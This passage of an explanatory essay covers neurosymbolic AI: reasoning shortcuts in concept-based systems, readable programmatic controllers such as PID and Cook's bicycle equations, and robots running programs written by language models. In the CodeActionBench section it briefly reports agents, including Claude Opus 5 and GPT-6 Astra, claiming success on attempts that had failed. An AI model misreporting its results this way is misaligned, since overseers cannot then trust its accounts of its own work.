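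Then someone reuses the system in an ambulance and adds a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. The new rule is readable and sensible, but the ambulance will now drive at pedestrians. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes more generally that these errors surface only in later tasks that reuse the concepts.

This is a problem for the argument for symbolic rules, because the editor changed only what she meant to change. Even a mathematical proof that the original car always stops for pedestrians would have been about the symbol "pedestrian", not people in the road.

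The problem can get worse if the system also learns its rules, as most concept bottleneck models do, because wrong symbols and wrong rules can then combine to produce correct answers. According to Marconato and colleagues, even labelling the concepts does not guarantee that such a system learns the right rules.

### How many wrong readings fit

Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that counts the wrong readings consistent with a set of rules and answers, stopping at 10,000. A second program then fixed the meaning of one symbol at a time until only the correct reading remained. These are their results for four of the eight tasks they tried:

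| Task | Items to identify | Wrong readings that fit | Wrong readings if no two items share a meaning | Meanings the program had to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding digits 0 to 9, with only some pairs in training | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving decisions from dashboard cameras | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |

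For the shapes and the driving, the researchers used only two to eight invented examples, so a full training set could rule out many of these readings. Even so, both tasks differ sharply from the digit task, where arithmetic relates the symbols so closely that one or two labels determine the meanings of the rest. A rule such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" barely constrains what its symbols mean, and in the driving task the program had to fix the meaning of every symbol.

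### One labelled picture per digit

Counting shows which wrong readings are possible but not which ones networks learn. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained four existing systems on the task with ten digits and checked how they read each picture. The systems identified 3% to 13% of the digits correctly, about what guessing would achieve. They left roughly seven or eight of the ten numbers unused, so they read many different digits as the same number.

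Andolfi and Giunchiglia then gave each system one labelled picture per digit. Their network turns every picture into a vector and treats the vectors of the labelled pictures as prototypes. The probability that a new picture shows digit c depends on d, its distance from each prototype:

p(c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ²)

If a picture's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for 3 and 3 from the prototype for 8, and the other prototypes are far away, the probability that it is a 3 is about 0.88. Throughout training, the reading of a picture therefore depends on both its appearance and whether the sum is correct. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains why so few labels can be enough. Nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, but only one pair also matches each picture to the digit whose labelled examples it resembles.

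With prototypes, the four systems identified 95% to 98% of the digits. Training ordinary networks beforehand on the labelled pictures and more than 150 altered copies raised accuracy to only 33% to 64%. Accuracy evidently depends on how the system uses the labels as well as how many there are.

Methods that need no labels did much worse on the same task. One makes the network reconstruct each picture from its symbols, which discourages it from using one symbol for two digits. Another rewards the network for using all the symbols about equally often. The researchers tried both methods on three systems, along with a third method, labelling every 4 and 9. None of the methods fixed the problem in any system when used alone. Combining all three worked well for two of the systems but not for the third.

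One drawback of prototypes is that someone has to label an example of every concept. In the task with coloured shapes, one system's concept score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no example, and to 0.42 when two had none. The method also assumes that the network represents pictures of the same thing similarly, which is more likely to be true for digits than for traffic.

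The driving results are much less encouraging. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each, for a total of 2,646 labels. The concept score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a spread of about 0.15, so the gain may be due to chance. The network used many more of its symbols than before, but it still identified what was on the road very poorly.

Designers could use a large pretrained model to label images instead of paying people. Marconato and colleagues warn that such models can get even basic visual concepts wrong, though the tests they cite date from 2025 and used models that are now old. People would still have to check a sample of the labels.

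### Finding the symbols not to trust

Even without enough labels, it would help to know which symbols are doubtful. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears that trains several networks on the same task and pushes them towards different readings, all of which must give the right answers. One network may classify pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Both will probably agree about green lights, because the driving rules leave no other way to get the answers right. Averaging their outputs makes the system uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but keeps it confident about green ones.

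The method shows where labels would be most useful, and it would have given the ambulance's designers a reason to look at "red light" before they wrote a rule about it. Ordinary systems give no such warning because they tend to be as confident about wrong symbols as about right ones. However, the method does not correct anything, and it requires training five to ten networks instead of one.

### Symbolic seams

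Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose standard checkpoints between the parts of an AI system, which they call symbolic seams. Between the soup robot's network and its rules, for example, the network would have to produce an object in an agreed format:

`{car_coming: yes, confidence: 0.93, camera: front, time: 18:02}`

The format is "typed", meaning that it specifies what kind of value each field may hold, so the seam would reject a confidence of 7. The seam then checks the object against a numbered version of the rules and logs the result:

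(incoming object, rules version v) → (outgoing object, status, trace)

The trace records which version of the rules applied and what evidence the system used. As with version control, the owner can restore an earlier version of the rules if a change goes wrong. If she replaces the network, she can test the new one where it connects to the rules, without retesting the whole robot. Schuler and colleagues' own example is an office assistant whose approval rules keep changing.

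Schuler and colleagues report no working system or experiment. They suggest testing the idea by measuring how far the effects of a change spread, how much work it takes to recheck the system, and how often a change breaks the agreed format. Segerie and Gédéon swapped one petal detector for another in their flower classifier, which is modest evidence that replacing a part behind a fixed interface can work, but the classifier had no versioned rules or logs. Schuler and colleagues also concede that a system trained as a whole may perform better, because its parts can adapt to one another in ways that a fixed interface prevents.

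An interface between perception and rules would not by itself have prevented the ambulance error, because "red light" is a permitted value and the rules handled it correctly. The interface could also require that reports made with 90% confidence be right about 90% of the time, as Schuler and colleagues suggest, but checking this requires images in which someone has already identified the pedestrians. Readable rules are only as trustworthy as the perception that supplies their inputs, so people have to test that perception separately, against the world and not just against the system's answers.

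This is manageable when there are few symbols. Testers would need 2,100 labelled images to test each of the driving task's 21 concepts with 100 images, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of entries in Co-LMLM's store. If the network classified one pedestrian in 20 as a red light, 100 random images of pedestrians would reveal the mistake more than 99% of the time. But the test would cover only conditions like those in the images, so a car that passed with daylight images would need another set of images for driving at night.

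## Why motor skills are hard to write down, and controllers that are programs

The soup robot's rules also need something to carry them out. Once a rule has settled that the robot should cross Mill Lane, its motors need new commands many times a second, and these commands have to keep a full cup level. Designers usually leave this work to a neural network, on the grounds that nobody can say how to do it. But people use that phrase for several different claims:

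| Claim | Example | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The performer cannot say how she does it | A cyclist who has never noticed how she steers | Someone else may work it out by watching or measuring her |
| No short program can do it | Perhaps recognising faces | Nothing, if the claim is true |
| A program does it, but people cannot understand the program | A trained neural network | Someone may find a clearer program that does the same job |
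| Nobody has found a program yet | Kneading bread by machine, until the 1980s | A search may find one |

An observer can sometimes describe the part of a motor skill that a machine needs, even if the skilled person doesn't explain it. In 1985, the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread machine but could not get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, who worked on its software, became an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of experiments, the engineers had a prototype that did the same, with ribs inside the case to hold the dough.

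The claim that no short program exists is the hardest to establish. A long, unsuccessful search is some evidence for it, but computer scientists have proved that no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a given output.

### The physics of a turning bicycle

Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle is a good test, because the physics of a steady turn is simple. If a bicycle leans at an angle θ, gravity tips it further over with an effect proportional to g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it is also turning in a circle of radius r at speed v, the centrifugal effect pushes it upright in proportion to (v²/r) cos θ. The lean stays the same when the two are equal, so

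r = v² / (g tan θ)

At 5 metres per second, with a lean of 5 degrees, this gives

r = 25 / (9.81 × 0.0875) ≈ 29 metres

A beginner who memorises the formula will still fall off. She cannot measure her lean to the nearest degree, and the formula does not tell her how hard to push the handlebars. The balance is also unstable. If a gust of wind increases her lean to 6 degrees, she needs a turn with a radius of 24 metres. On the 29-metre curve she will keep falling inward, so she has to tighten the turn at once and then respond to whatever happens next.

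The formula also doesn't explain how to start a turn. To lean right, a cyclist must first push the handlebars gently to the left, which moves the wheels out from under her. At very low speeds the formula fails, because the centrifugal force is too weak to hold the bicycle up. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, a related force from turning the handlebars quickly then takes its place.

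What a rider needs is a policy, which connects what she senses now to what she should do next. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, found a very short one. He built a simulated bicycle and had people steer it from a keyboard. Although he could ride a real bicycle, he had to learn again from scratch, and at first he suspected a bug because he had to push left to go right. Recordings of people's rides told him surprisingly little. Their own descriptions were more useful, because they had all learned to concentrate on how far the bicycle was leaning. He turned this into two equations:

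target lean = limit(c₁ × (desired direction − current direction))

push on handlebars = c₂ × (target lean − current lean) − c₃ × (rate at which the lean is changing)

The "limit" function prevents extreme leans. The three constants depend on the bicycle, but their exact values don't matter much. The controller worked almost immediately and steered more accurately than the people whose descriptions it was based on. An earlier program that learned by trial and error had needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

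A short, readable program exists for this bicycle, and riders could describe the most important part of it. Real riders may do something similar. Recordings of people on a bicycle without the usual self-steering forks suggest that they react continuously to how fast the lean is changing and occasionally correct the lean itself. These two responses correspond to the two parts of Cook's second equation.

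Cook's bicycle is easier to control than a real one in some ways, since its wheels cannot skid. The controller also does not damp the wobbles that arise at low speed or in sharp turns. A machine that can already measure its lean and push its handlebars can use the equations immediately, but a person cannot learn to ride by reading them, because people have no way to put the three constants directly into their motor control.

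### Learning without remembering

The best-known evidence that skills are separate from facts comes from a patient known as H.M. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, which left him almost unable to form lasting memories of facts and events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star between two outlines while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Over 30 trials in three days, he became faster and made fewer errors, although he never remembered having done the task before. In a later study, he still had the skill after nearly a year.

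H.M. could learn other movements too. Shadmehr (2013), who tested him with a robotic arm that pushed his hand off course, recalls that H.M. learned to compensate within minutes. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes a study in which nine patients with another form of amnesia also learned to keep a stylus on a moving target, as did nine people without it.

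Stanley and Krakauer accept these results but deny that H.M. acquired a motor skill, because he needed fresh instructions every day. A tennis player who had to be told every day what a racket is for would not count as skilled. They also point to a study in which amnesic patients learned to use unfamiliar tools. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if someone explained the tools again each time.

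One could object that instructions only tell a person which task to do, and that a pianist who forgets which piece was requested still knows how to play. This objection works better for the star than for the tools, because the patients had to hear how to use a tool, not just which one to pick up. Stanley and Krakauer also argue that practice and knowledge build on each other. They mention the Fosbury flop, in which a high jumper goes over the bar backwards. An athlete can learn from one sentence that this is possible, but then needs months to do it well.

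H.M. got better at tracing stars in a mirror even though he couldn't remember practicing. He was rather like a soup robot whose owner deletes its symbolic store every night but leaves its network unchanged. She has to explain the job again each morning, yet the robot spills less and less. This supports the proposal to store facts and skills separately, as long as neither part is expected to do the whole job. But H.M.'s inability to remember his practice is not evidence that a program for mirror tracing would be long or hard to read.

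### A motor skill in one line

Engineers have used short formulas to control machines for about a century. The most common is PID control, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

u = K_P e + K_I ∫ e dt + K_D (de/dt)

Here e is the error, the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value a sensor reads, and u is the command to the motor. The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that have built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

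To keep a cup level, the soup robot could use its tilt as the error and turn its wrist by u. Suppose the constants are 2, 0.5 and 1. The error is 3 degrees, has built up to 4 degree-seconds and is shrinking by 2 degrees per second. The command is then

u = 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 1 × (−2) = 6

The last term reduces the command because the cup is already returning to level, and a stronger turn might tip it the other way. Cook's second equation is nearly the same formula without the middle term.

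PID control is a simple programmatic policy, a policy written as a readable program instead of a neural network. The engineer still has to choose what to measure, what value to aim for and how large the constants should be. The first two choices are obvious for keeping a cup level but not for catching a falling one.

### Programs that imitate a neural driver

One PID formula cannot drive a racing car well, because the right speed depends on where the car is. In 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), which looks for programs that switch between several such formulas. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, explain how it works and re-examine its results:

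1. Train a neural network to drive in a simulator by trial and error.
2. Record what the network does in many situations.
3. Generate candidate programs in a small language that allows sensor readings, PID formulas and if-then-else.
4. Adjust the constants in each candidate until its actions match the network's as closely as possible.
5. Choose the candidate that drives best, and improve it with small changes that make it drive better or imitate the network more closely.

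One accelerator program in this language sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. It uses the constants 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 in both cases.

The language may be unable to express what the network does, a problem researchers call the representation gap. Suppose the network takes four bends at 40, 60, 80 and 100 kilometres per hour, but the language allows only two target speeds. The closest imitation would use 50 for the two slower bends and 90 for the two faster ones, which may be too fast for the bends that need 40 and 80. A safe program would use 40 and 80, and take each of the other two bends 20 kilometres per hour slower than the network does. PROPEL, a later method by Verma and colleagues, narrows the gap by training the network to stay close to what a program can express.

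The original experiments suggested a trade-off, in which programs were slower than networks but coped better with unfamiliar tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped better because they were slower. They trained new networks with a different reward:

reward = βV cos φ − |V sin φ| − V|d|

V is the car's speed, φ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line, on a scale where 1 is the edge. When the car is pointing straight along the track, the reward is V(β − |d|). The original experiments set β to 1, so a car at d = 0.6 earned 0.4V and gained by going faster. With β at 0.5, the same car earns −0.1V and gains by slowing down. These are the lap times in minutes and seconds:

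| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (used in training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (used in training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

The cautious reward removed most of the crashes, so the programs owed much of their apparent advantage to their lower speed. However, the percentages cover only networks that had learned to complete their training track (13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg). The programs' disadvantage in speed is clearest at Aalborg, where the program took 45% longer than the faster network. Some of that difference may be due to the representation gap, and some to the search missing better programs.

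Such programs can be hard for an automatic search to find, even when a person can write them in a few lines. To leave a tight parking space, a car has to move forward and left until it is close to the car in front, then back and right, and so on until it is clear. Rajabpour and colleagues ran a search for programs that do this 30 times, and only two of the programs it found succeeded from all 100 starting positions, both in the spaces used for training and in tighter ones. None of 15 neural networks managed this in the tighter spaces. But neither method was reliable. On average, the programs got out of the tighter spaces 16% of the time and the networks 18%.

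### Controllers written by language models

A language model can use what it has learned about physics and programming to propose a program, so it does not need a small special language. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write programs for LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. Their system tested each program over ten episodes, then had GPT-4o revise the better ones using statistics and descriptions of what had gone wrong.

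After about 200 requests to GPT-4o, the best program had 59 lines. It fires the main engine when the craft is falling faster than a set limit, which is 1.0 in the game's units at high altitude, 0.5 lower down, and 0.2 just above the ground. Anyone who wants softer landings can see which number to try changing first.

The program landed 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a neural network trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method. The network had a higher average score, 214 compared with 144, because the program scored very badly when it failed. If Guo and colleagues measured success over ten episodes, as they did when choosing programs, the difference is a single landing. They also used PPO's default settings, and tuning those might improve the network's results. The experiment shows that a readable program can land the craft fairly often, but not that it flies better than the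 network.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, tested a similar method on six Atari video games. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program, saw a record of how it played, and revised it, for up to 20 episodes. In Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, one early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The revised program used

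target height = ball's height + 5 × (change in height per step)

It also reduced the program's error tolerance from 8 pixels to 4. With these two changes, the score rose from −8 to +18.

The programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps of practice. With 20 million steps, PPO won at Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still lost at the other three. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most games. These comparisons use each run's best score, though, and revisions often made a program worse. Across all the runs, 72% of episodes scored below the best program found up to that point. The programs also received the positions and speeds of the objects on the screen, so they did not have to recognise a ball in a picture.

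Another test separated the structure of a program from its numbers. Ahmed and colleagues had the language model write programs for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, and then changed the game's physics in eight ways. Under four of the changes, including stronger gravity and narrower gaps, all three programs survived to the end of the test unchanged. The researchers refitted five of the remaining cases, and adjusting only the numbers restored full survival in three. It did not help when gravity pulled upward, because the bird then needed a different rule.

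### Tuning the numbers

Language models are better at proposing the form of a controller than at choosing its constants. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, therefore had a small language model write programs and a separate optimiser adjust every number in them. The optimiser changes the numbers slightly at random, runs the simulation, keeps any improvement and repeats this 100 times. With the same total running time, tuning raised the score on all five tasks:

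| Simulated task | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Running on two legs | 159 | 252 |
| Walking on four legs | 62 | 181 |
| Walking backwards with a model of a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1 | 34 | 153 |

The gains were largest for the bodies with the most joints. Bosio and colleagues did not compare the programs with neural controllers, so the scores show that tuning helps, but not whether programs work better than neural controllers.

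Their pendulum program is a good example of a readable skill. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly. While the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the program pushes it in whichever direction it is already moving, as you would push a child on a swing. Closer to the top, the program switches to a formula much like PID control to keep the pendulum balanced.

### Where neural controllers lead

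For bodies with many joints, Ahmed and colleagues divided the work differently. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 14 named quantities, such as the body's height or the sum of the back leg's joint angles, and a random search fitted the weights that turn them into motor commands:

commands = limit(W × quantities)

W is a table of numbers with one row for each motor. The table below gives results for five of the ten simulated bodies. The planner chose its moves by testing them in a perfect copy of the simulator.

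| Body | Score of program | Score of planner | Distance the program covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 893 | 212.6 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | 318 | 12.8 m |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 335 | 3.1 m |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 229 | 1.5 m |
| Humanoid | 473 | 1,861 | −0.4 m |

The distances are more informative than the scores because Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid earn points at every step for not falling over, so a program can score well by standing nearly still. The programs beat CQL, the only neural method in this comparison, on all ten bodies, but CQL learns from recorded data instead of practising. The programs still score far below neural controllers that practised by trial and error, which by 2018 had passed 10,000 on HalfCheetah and 5,000 on Humanoid in earlier versions of these tasks.

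Neural controllers have also worked on real robots in harder conditions. In 2020, researchers led from ETH Zurich trained one in simulation and used it to walk a four-legged robot over mud, snow and rubble without cameras. It outperformed the hand-designed controller they compared it with. In 2019, OpenAI used a neural controller to make a robot hand turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which face to turn next, so the network had to learn only the motor skill. The hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time, mostly because it dropped the cube or could not finish a turn. None of the program-writing studies here attempted anything comparable on a real robot.

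These results do not show that walking or handling objects requires a long program. For each body, Claude wrote only six sets of quantities and never saw how well they had worked. Rough ground and slippery objects may require far more than 14 quantities, or quantities that nobody has thought of yet. For now, a designer who needs a robot to cross rubble has good reason to choose a network.

Programs are fast. Ahmed and colleagues' Atari programs chose an action in 11 millionths of a second, compared with 77 millionths for PPO and more than a second for a language model that chose each move itself. This speed makes it practical for a language model to write the controller beforehand, even if the model itself is much too slow to balance a cup.

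### Reading a program full of tuned numbers

Bosio and colleagues say that people can read, edit and debug their programs, which are all under 35 lines. This is true of the pendulum program, but less clearly true of the others.

The two-legged runner's program labels its fourth to sixth inputs "vel", for velocity, and its seventh to ninth inputs "ang_vel", for angular velocity. But the program's own description of its inputs lists the first eight as positions and the next nine as velocities. Three of the four inputs that affect the runner's movements are therefore positions labelled as velocities. The runner still runs at 2.5 metres per second. Although the program is written in plain Python, its variable names don't faithfully describe what it computes, and a reader who trusted them would badly misunderstand it.

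The program for catching a ball moves the cup sideways only if the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance cannot be negative, so the condition is always true and has no effect. The language model probably wrote a sensible threshold, which the optimiser then changed without regard to its meaning. Ahmed and colleagues' Flappy Bird program has a similar flaw. At three points it checks how fast the bird is falling, but it does the same thing whatever the speed. Someone who edited one of these speeds to change how the bird flies would see no difference.

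Ordinary software tools could find many of these problems, and could remove a condition that is always true or merge two branches with the same result without changing the program's behaviour. A designer could also stop the optimiser from making a distance negative. Nobody can clean up a neural network in this way, because its weights have no intended meanings to compare with what they do.

The weights in W are harder to interpret and adjust. HalfCheetah has six motors, so W contains 6 × 14 = 84 weights. Ahmed and colleagues print the 14 quantities but not the weights. They report that the largest weights mostly belong to quantities that describe the body's current state, while quantities that follow a fixed rhythm have smaller weights. This suggests that the cheetah adjusts its stride to its body's current state instead of repeating a set pattern. But no single weight sets its speed or stride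 length. Both depend on all the weights together and on how the body responds, so someone who wanted a slower cheetah would have to refit the weights with a different reward.

Even a few constants can mislead a reader. Suppose the racing program's target engine speed is 0.44, and the last two readings were 0.38 and 0.39. The engine is too slow, so a reader would expect the program to accelerate. The present error contributes 3.97 × 0.05, or about 0.20, but the rising speed contributes 48.79 × (0.38 − 0.39), or about −0.49. The term for past errors is tiny, so the total is negative and the program eases off. A reader can work this out with a calculator but probably wouldn't see it at a glance.

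Some numbers in a controller are therefore much easier to inspect than others. Targets and limits, such as the landing craft's maximum safe speed or the most force the soup robot may use on a cup, have meanings outside the program, so an owner can read them, disagree with them and change them. Constants such as 48.79 mean little on their own, and engineers normally choose them by testing.

If the formula is short enough, mathematics can sometimes replace the tests. Suppose the cup's tilt x responds to the robot's wrist according to

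x″ = −K_P x − K_D x′

where x′ is the rate at which the tilt is changing and x″ is its acceleration. Any tilt will then die away as long as both constants are positive, whatever their exact values. An inspector has only to check two signs, and does not need to know why the optimiser chose 2 instead of 3. She does have to check that the real wrist follows the equation, which it may stop doing when the soup begins to slosh.

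## Robots that run on programs written by AI agents

A robot has to find a cup and pick it up before it can use a formula to keep the cup level. Since 2022, researchers have had language models write programs for this kind of task. By late 2026, real robots running such programs could plug in a charger, unscrew a bottle cap and pack a pair of shoes. The design is similar to the soup robot's, with a readable high-level procedure and lower-level components, some of them neural.

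### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose the owner tells the robot to put the cup on a tray. A typical system goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A language model turns the instruction into a program | Neural |
| Perception | A network finds the cup in a camera image | Neural |
| Geometry | A formula turns the cup's place in the image into a position in the room | Classical |
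| Decisions | The program settles what to pick up, where to put it and what to do if the grasp fails | Symbolic |
| Inverse kinematics | A solver works out joint angles that bring the gripper to the cup | Classical control |
| Local control | A feedback loop drives the motors to those angles | Classical control |

The geometry is simple if the camera measures depth. A point that appears u pixels to the right of the image's centre, at a depth of Z, lies a distance

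X = uZ / f

to the right of the camera's axis, where f is the focal length in pixels. If u is 100, Z is 0.5 metres and f is 500, the cup is 0.1 metres to the right.

Inverse kinematics starts from where the hand should be and finds the joint angles. For an arm that moves in a flat plane, with an upper part of length a and a forearm of length b, the elbow must bend by an angle φ such that

cos φ = (x² + y² − a² − b²) / 2ab

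If both parts are 0.3 metres long and the cup is 0.3 metres forward and 0.3 metres up, the right-hand side is 0, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. The arm can reach the cup with the upper part level and the forearm vertical, or the other way round, and the solver has to pick one that doesn't hit the table. Real arms have more joints, but the program doesn't have to control them directly. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the program specifies a position and orientation for the gripper. The controller then finds the joint angles, plans a path within safe limits and uses feedback from the motors to follow it.

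### Code as Policies

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, gave OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on code, a few instructions with matching programs and a list of functions it could call. Codex then wrote programs for new instructions. Asked to move a cup a bit to the left, a system of this kind might write:

`x, y = find("cup")`

`pick_up("cup")`

`place_at(x - 0.1, y)`

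The model translated "a bit" into 0.1 metres. An owner who thinks that is too far can change the number. A network trained to move cups would also have to settle on a distance, but it would be encoded in the network's weights, where it would be harder to find and change.

The researchers compared the programs with CLIPort, a neural policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, on a simulated table of blocks and bowls. With familiar instructions and objects, the programs succeeded more often on tasks with many steps (97.2% against 78.8%) but less often on tasks that needed precise placement, such as laying blocks in a diagonal line (89.3% against 97.3%). With new instructions and new objects, the programs succeeded on 80.0% of the many-step tasks and 62.0% of the precise-placement tasks, while CLIPort almost never succeeded on either.

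Liang and colleagues acknowledged two limits. A program can react only to what its perception functions can describe, and no model at the time could detect whether a path was "bumpy". A program can also perform only the actions it has functions for. In the table-top tests, a ready-made function picked up one object and put it on another, so Codex never had to write code for grasping.

### How much the ready-made functions do

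Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured how much of the success comes from such functions. Twelve language models wrote one program each for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. The researchers took help away in steps:

1. The model gets the exact position of every object, and functions for whole actions.
2. It has to rely on cameras to find the objects.
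3. It gets only basic functions, such as one that finds an object's outline in an image and one that solves for joint angles, with examples of their use.
4. It gets the basic functions without the examples.

The models' average success fell as they received less help. Seven of the researchers also wrote programs from the basic functions, and these succeeded 88.5% of the time. No model matched that at step 4. However, the researchers could test and debug their programs, while each model had one attempt, so the comparison reflects the quality of the models' first drafts more than their full ability.

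Most of the models improved when they could see error messages and printed output and then try again. Adding raw camera images to this output made them worse, perhaps because models rarely train on code and pictures of robots together. They did better when a second model described in words what had changed in the scene. With retries and these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better using only the basic functions than it had in a single attempt using the ready-made actions.

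Fu and colleagues then collected helper functions that recurred in successful programs and saved nine of them in a library, much as Voyager did in Minecraft. An agent with this library, repeated attempts and several drafts to choose from matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. So people don't have to write the intermediate building blocks. The programs still relied on a solver and image networks that other people had built.

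### Deciding after each movement

In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the job between two agents in a system called URAI. A programming agent writes tools that each carry out a complete movement, such as approaching an object, grasping it, moving it, putting it down and backing away. An execution agent looks at the scene, calls a tool, looks at the result and chooses again.

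Four language models each served as the execution agent on five simulated tasks, with only five episodes per task. They succeeded in 18% of episodes when they directed the robot's fingertips one move at a time, and in 53% when they used the tools. Much of the gain came from the block-swapping task, where successes rose from 0 of 20 to 19 of 20. For that task, one of the tools already contained a procedure for placing a block on a pad. Without that task, the success rates were 22.5% and 42.5%.

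A second comparison kept the tools the same. Two of the models inspected the scene, then wrote a program that called the tools and ran to the end without further input from the models. These programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes (24%). When the same two models decided what to do after each call, they succeeded in 28 of 50 (56%). Five episodes are too few to establish a difference on any single task, but the pooled difference is too large to attribute to chance.

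*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even bigger gap. Its model completed 35.1% of 57 simulated tasks when it rewrote the robot's control code every 50 steps, compared with 3.5% when it wrote the code once. Of the failed grasps, 27.3% ended in a successful lift after a rewrite. The simulator gave the program the objects' exact positions, so the experiment isolates the value of correcting mistakes and provides little evidence about finding objects.

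In Jia and colleagues' system, the agent goes further and writes whatever code it needs during the task. With GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task set-ups on real robots, including throwing an object at a target (9 of 10 trials). In one run, a tube fell over whenever the gripper released it. The agent tilted its next grasp by 15 degrees, lowered the tube upright and checked that it stood.

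That run took 48.6 minutes, and the model's reasoning took up more than two thirds of that time. One way of folding a towel took an average of 51 minutes and cost an average of $24 in computing. A version that grouped routine movements cut the average time by more than half in each of the five set-ups where the researchers tried it.

### Folding a shirt

URAI's tools did not help with folding clothes. The agents succeeded in 3 of 20 simulated episodes with the tools and 4 of 20 without.

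With advice from one of the researchers, the programming agent had revised this tool, a general pick-and-place function, seven times. The first version would not pick up the shirt because it classified the shirt as a large rigid object. A later version used a high estimate of the cloth's thickness near the drop point instead of a typical one, so that the fingers would let go above a layer already folded. These changes are readable and have a clear purpose, and they worked. A person who used the finished tool by clicking on points in the image folded the shirt in 4 of 5 episodes.

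The code therefore held enough of the movement. What the models lacked was a sense of where to pinch. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly failed by picking the very tip of a sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing. Over all five tasks, a person using the same tools succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes. (On a real robot, GPT-6 Astra did fold clothes in 8 of 10 trials, so the simulated result may be harsher than it needs to be.)

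In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that choosing the right spot is a large part of the difficulty. They gave nine agents 25 simulated tasks without a depth camera or a separate network for finding objects, so each model had to work out positions from ordinary images. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. In 280 of the 491 failures, the robot was never confirmed to have reached the right place. The strongest agents failed more often at later stages, by losing their hold on an object or placing it badly.

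The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. Claude Opus 5 reported success in 34% of its failed attempts in one set-up and 27% in another, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 15%. A log can show that every movement was completed as commanded even when the cup has ended up on the floor.

### Programs that run without the agent

These results make it look as though nobody can write a good robot program in advance. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) is strong evidence that somebody can. Claude Opus 5.5 developed a separate program for each of eight tasks on a real two-armed robot, with at most ten occasions on which a person reset the scene for it. The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times with no language model involved:

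| Task | Successes out of 30 | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 30 | 1.65 |
| Putting pieces of chicken on a plate | 29 | 1.12 |
| Stacking cups inside one another | 28 | 1.58 |
| Turning a parcel the right way | 28 | 0.97 |
| Removing a bottle cap | 27 | 2.23 |
| Putting flowers in a vase | 27 | 1.37 |
| Packing shoes in a box | 27 | 2.27 |
| Packing bags of bread in a box | 25 | 1.93 |

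The total is 221 of 240, or 92.1%. The programs were frozen, so their rules for calculating movements stayed the same, but in every run they used the cameras and based the movements on what they found.

The contrast with URAI's fixed programs probably exists partly because Claude had tried its programs on the robot and corrected them. The models that wrote URAI's programs could inspect the scene and make dry runs, but could not revise a program after watching it fail.

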